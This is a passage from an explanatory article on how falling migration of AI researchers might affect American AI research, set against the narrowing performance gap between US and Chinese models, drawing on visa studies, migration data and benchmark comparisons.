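The studies agree more closely about American workers. In the first, the workers pushed out were mainly other immigrants. In the second, the number of American-born graduates at the winning companies didn't fall overall, but young American graduates who had been at a winning company for several years earned about 5% less and were more likely to leave.

A fall in arrivals could hurt new AI companies first. Each visa added about one worker at companies with fewer than ten employees, but far less than one at larger companies. Google can probably find another good engineer, or hire the same one in Zurich, while a startup that loses its only machine learning specialist may have no substitute.

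Neither study is about AI researchers, and both leave out universities. Mahajan and colleagues also warn that comparing companies can't show the effect on the whole economy. If one company fails to hire a worker who then joins another company in the United States, the country loses less than the first company does.

### How much does the number of researchers matter?

Zeki's data show a net gain of 312 in 2025, only 0.14% of the AI authors and inventors already in the United States, so losing it for a year would hardly be noticeable. But if the annual gain stayed at 312 for ten years instead of returning to its 2022 level, the country would have about 36,000 fewer researchers, equal to 16% of its current total. Compared with a return to the 2024 level, the shortfall would be about 12,500, or 6%. Late data probably make the 2025 gain look too small, so the true shortfall would be smaller.

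A 6% smaller workforce wouldn't necessarily produce 6% less progress, because a country with fewer papers can still have more of the ones reviewers rate highest. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary papers and 30% on the top-rated 4%, which were chosen for talks. American institutions accounted for roughly 30% and 40%, according to AI World.

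A few people can also have a very large effect. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) compares AI with early computer weather forecasting, which also depended on scarce machines and a small group of talented researchers. Individual moves, such as Carl-Gustaf Rossby's to Sweden, helped decide where forecasting developed.

This is a reason to worry less about the total, but not less about migration. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, among the strongest Chinese models, in July 2026. A count of departures would count Yang the same as anyone else.

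A shortage of computing power may limit American AI research more than a shortage of researchers. Fry and Glennon list computing power, data and skilled researchers as the three main inputs to advanced AI, and note that American companies run nearly two thirds of the world's AI computing centers. If researchers are already waiting for chips, adding another researcher helps little. But a good researcher can achieve more with a large supply of chips, which is one reason companies pay the best researchers so much and why many researchers want to work in America.

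Research done abroad also helps American companies. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reports that when scientists trained in the United States leave, the American share of patents citing their work falls but remains about half, while the share in their new countries rises from about 2% to 10%. The United States therefore keeps much of the benefit when a scientist leaves. It might benefit less from people who never come, since they don't build the same contacts there.

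AI systems could change how many researchers a country needs. Stanford HAI describes AI in science as "attempting full replacement of entire workflows," but when it discusses migration, it doesn't consider how this would affect demand for researchers.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The AI Index 2026 also reports that China has nearly caught up with the United States in model performance. As of March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. Lynch doesn't claim that the fall in migration narrowed this gap, though readers could easily infer it because her summary of the report puts the finding about performance directly before the one about migration.

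The decline in arrivals is unlikely to be why Chinese models caught up with American ones. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, before most of that year's fall in migration could have had any effect. The earlier decline was too small to explain R1's performance. If America's net gain of AI researchers had stayed at its 2022 level, the country would have had roughly 3,500 more of them by the end of 2024, an increase of less than 2%, and new arrivals need time to produce results.

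Zeki's data leave out China, so the migration figure doesn't show researchers moving there either. China relied mainly on people it had trained and kept, so it could have narrowed the gap even if migration to the United States had stayed the same.

Improvements in Chinese laboratories could also have caused the decline in arrivals by persuading researchers to stay in China. Or both changes could have other causes, such as Chinese investment in AI and a weak American job market.

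Testing whether migration affects AI research would require comparing the work of similar American laboratories several years after they lost different numbers of foreign recruits, for example because of visa lotteries. Comparing two countries' best models can't separate the effect of migration from the effects of chips, money and other differences between the countries.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two with questions that developers couldn't have trained on. The finding is consistent with the 2.7% figure, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

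Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between Chinese and US models in July. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot AI chose the benchmarks, so they may favor its model. *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (DW, 2026) put China's lag at "just a few months."

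In December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind.
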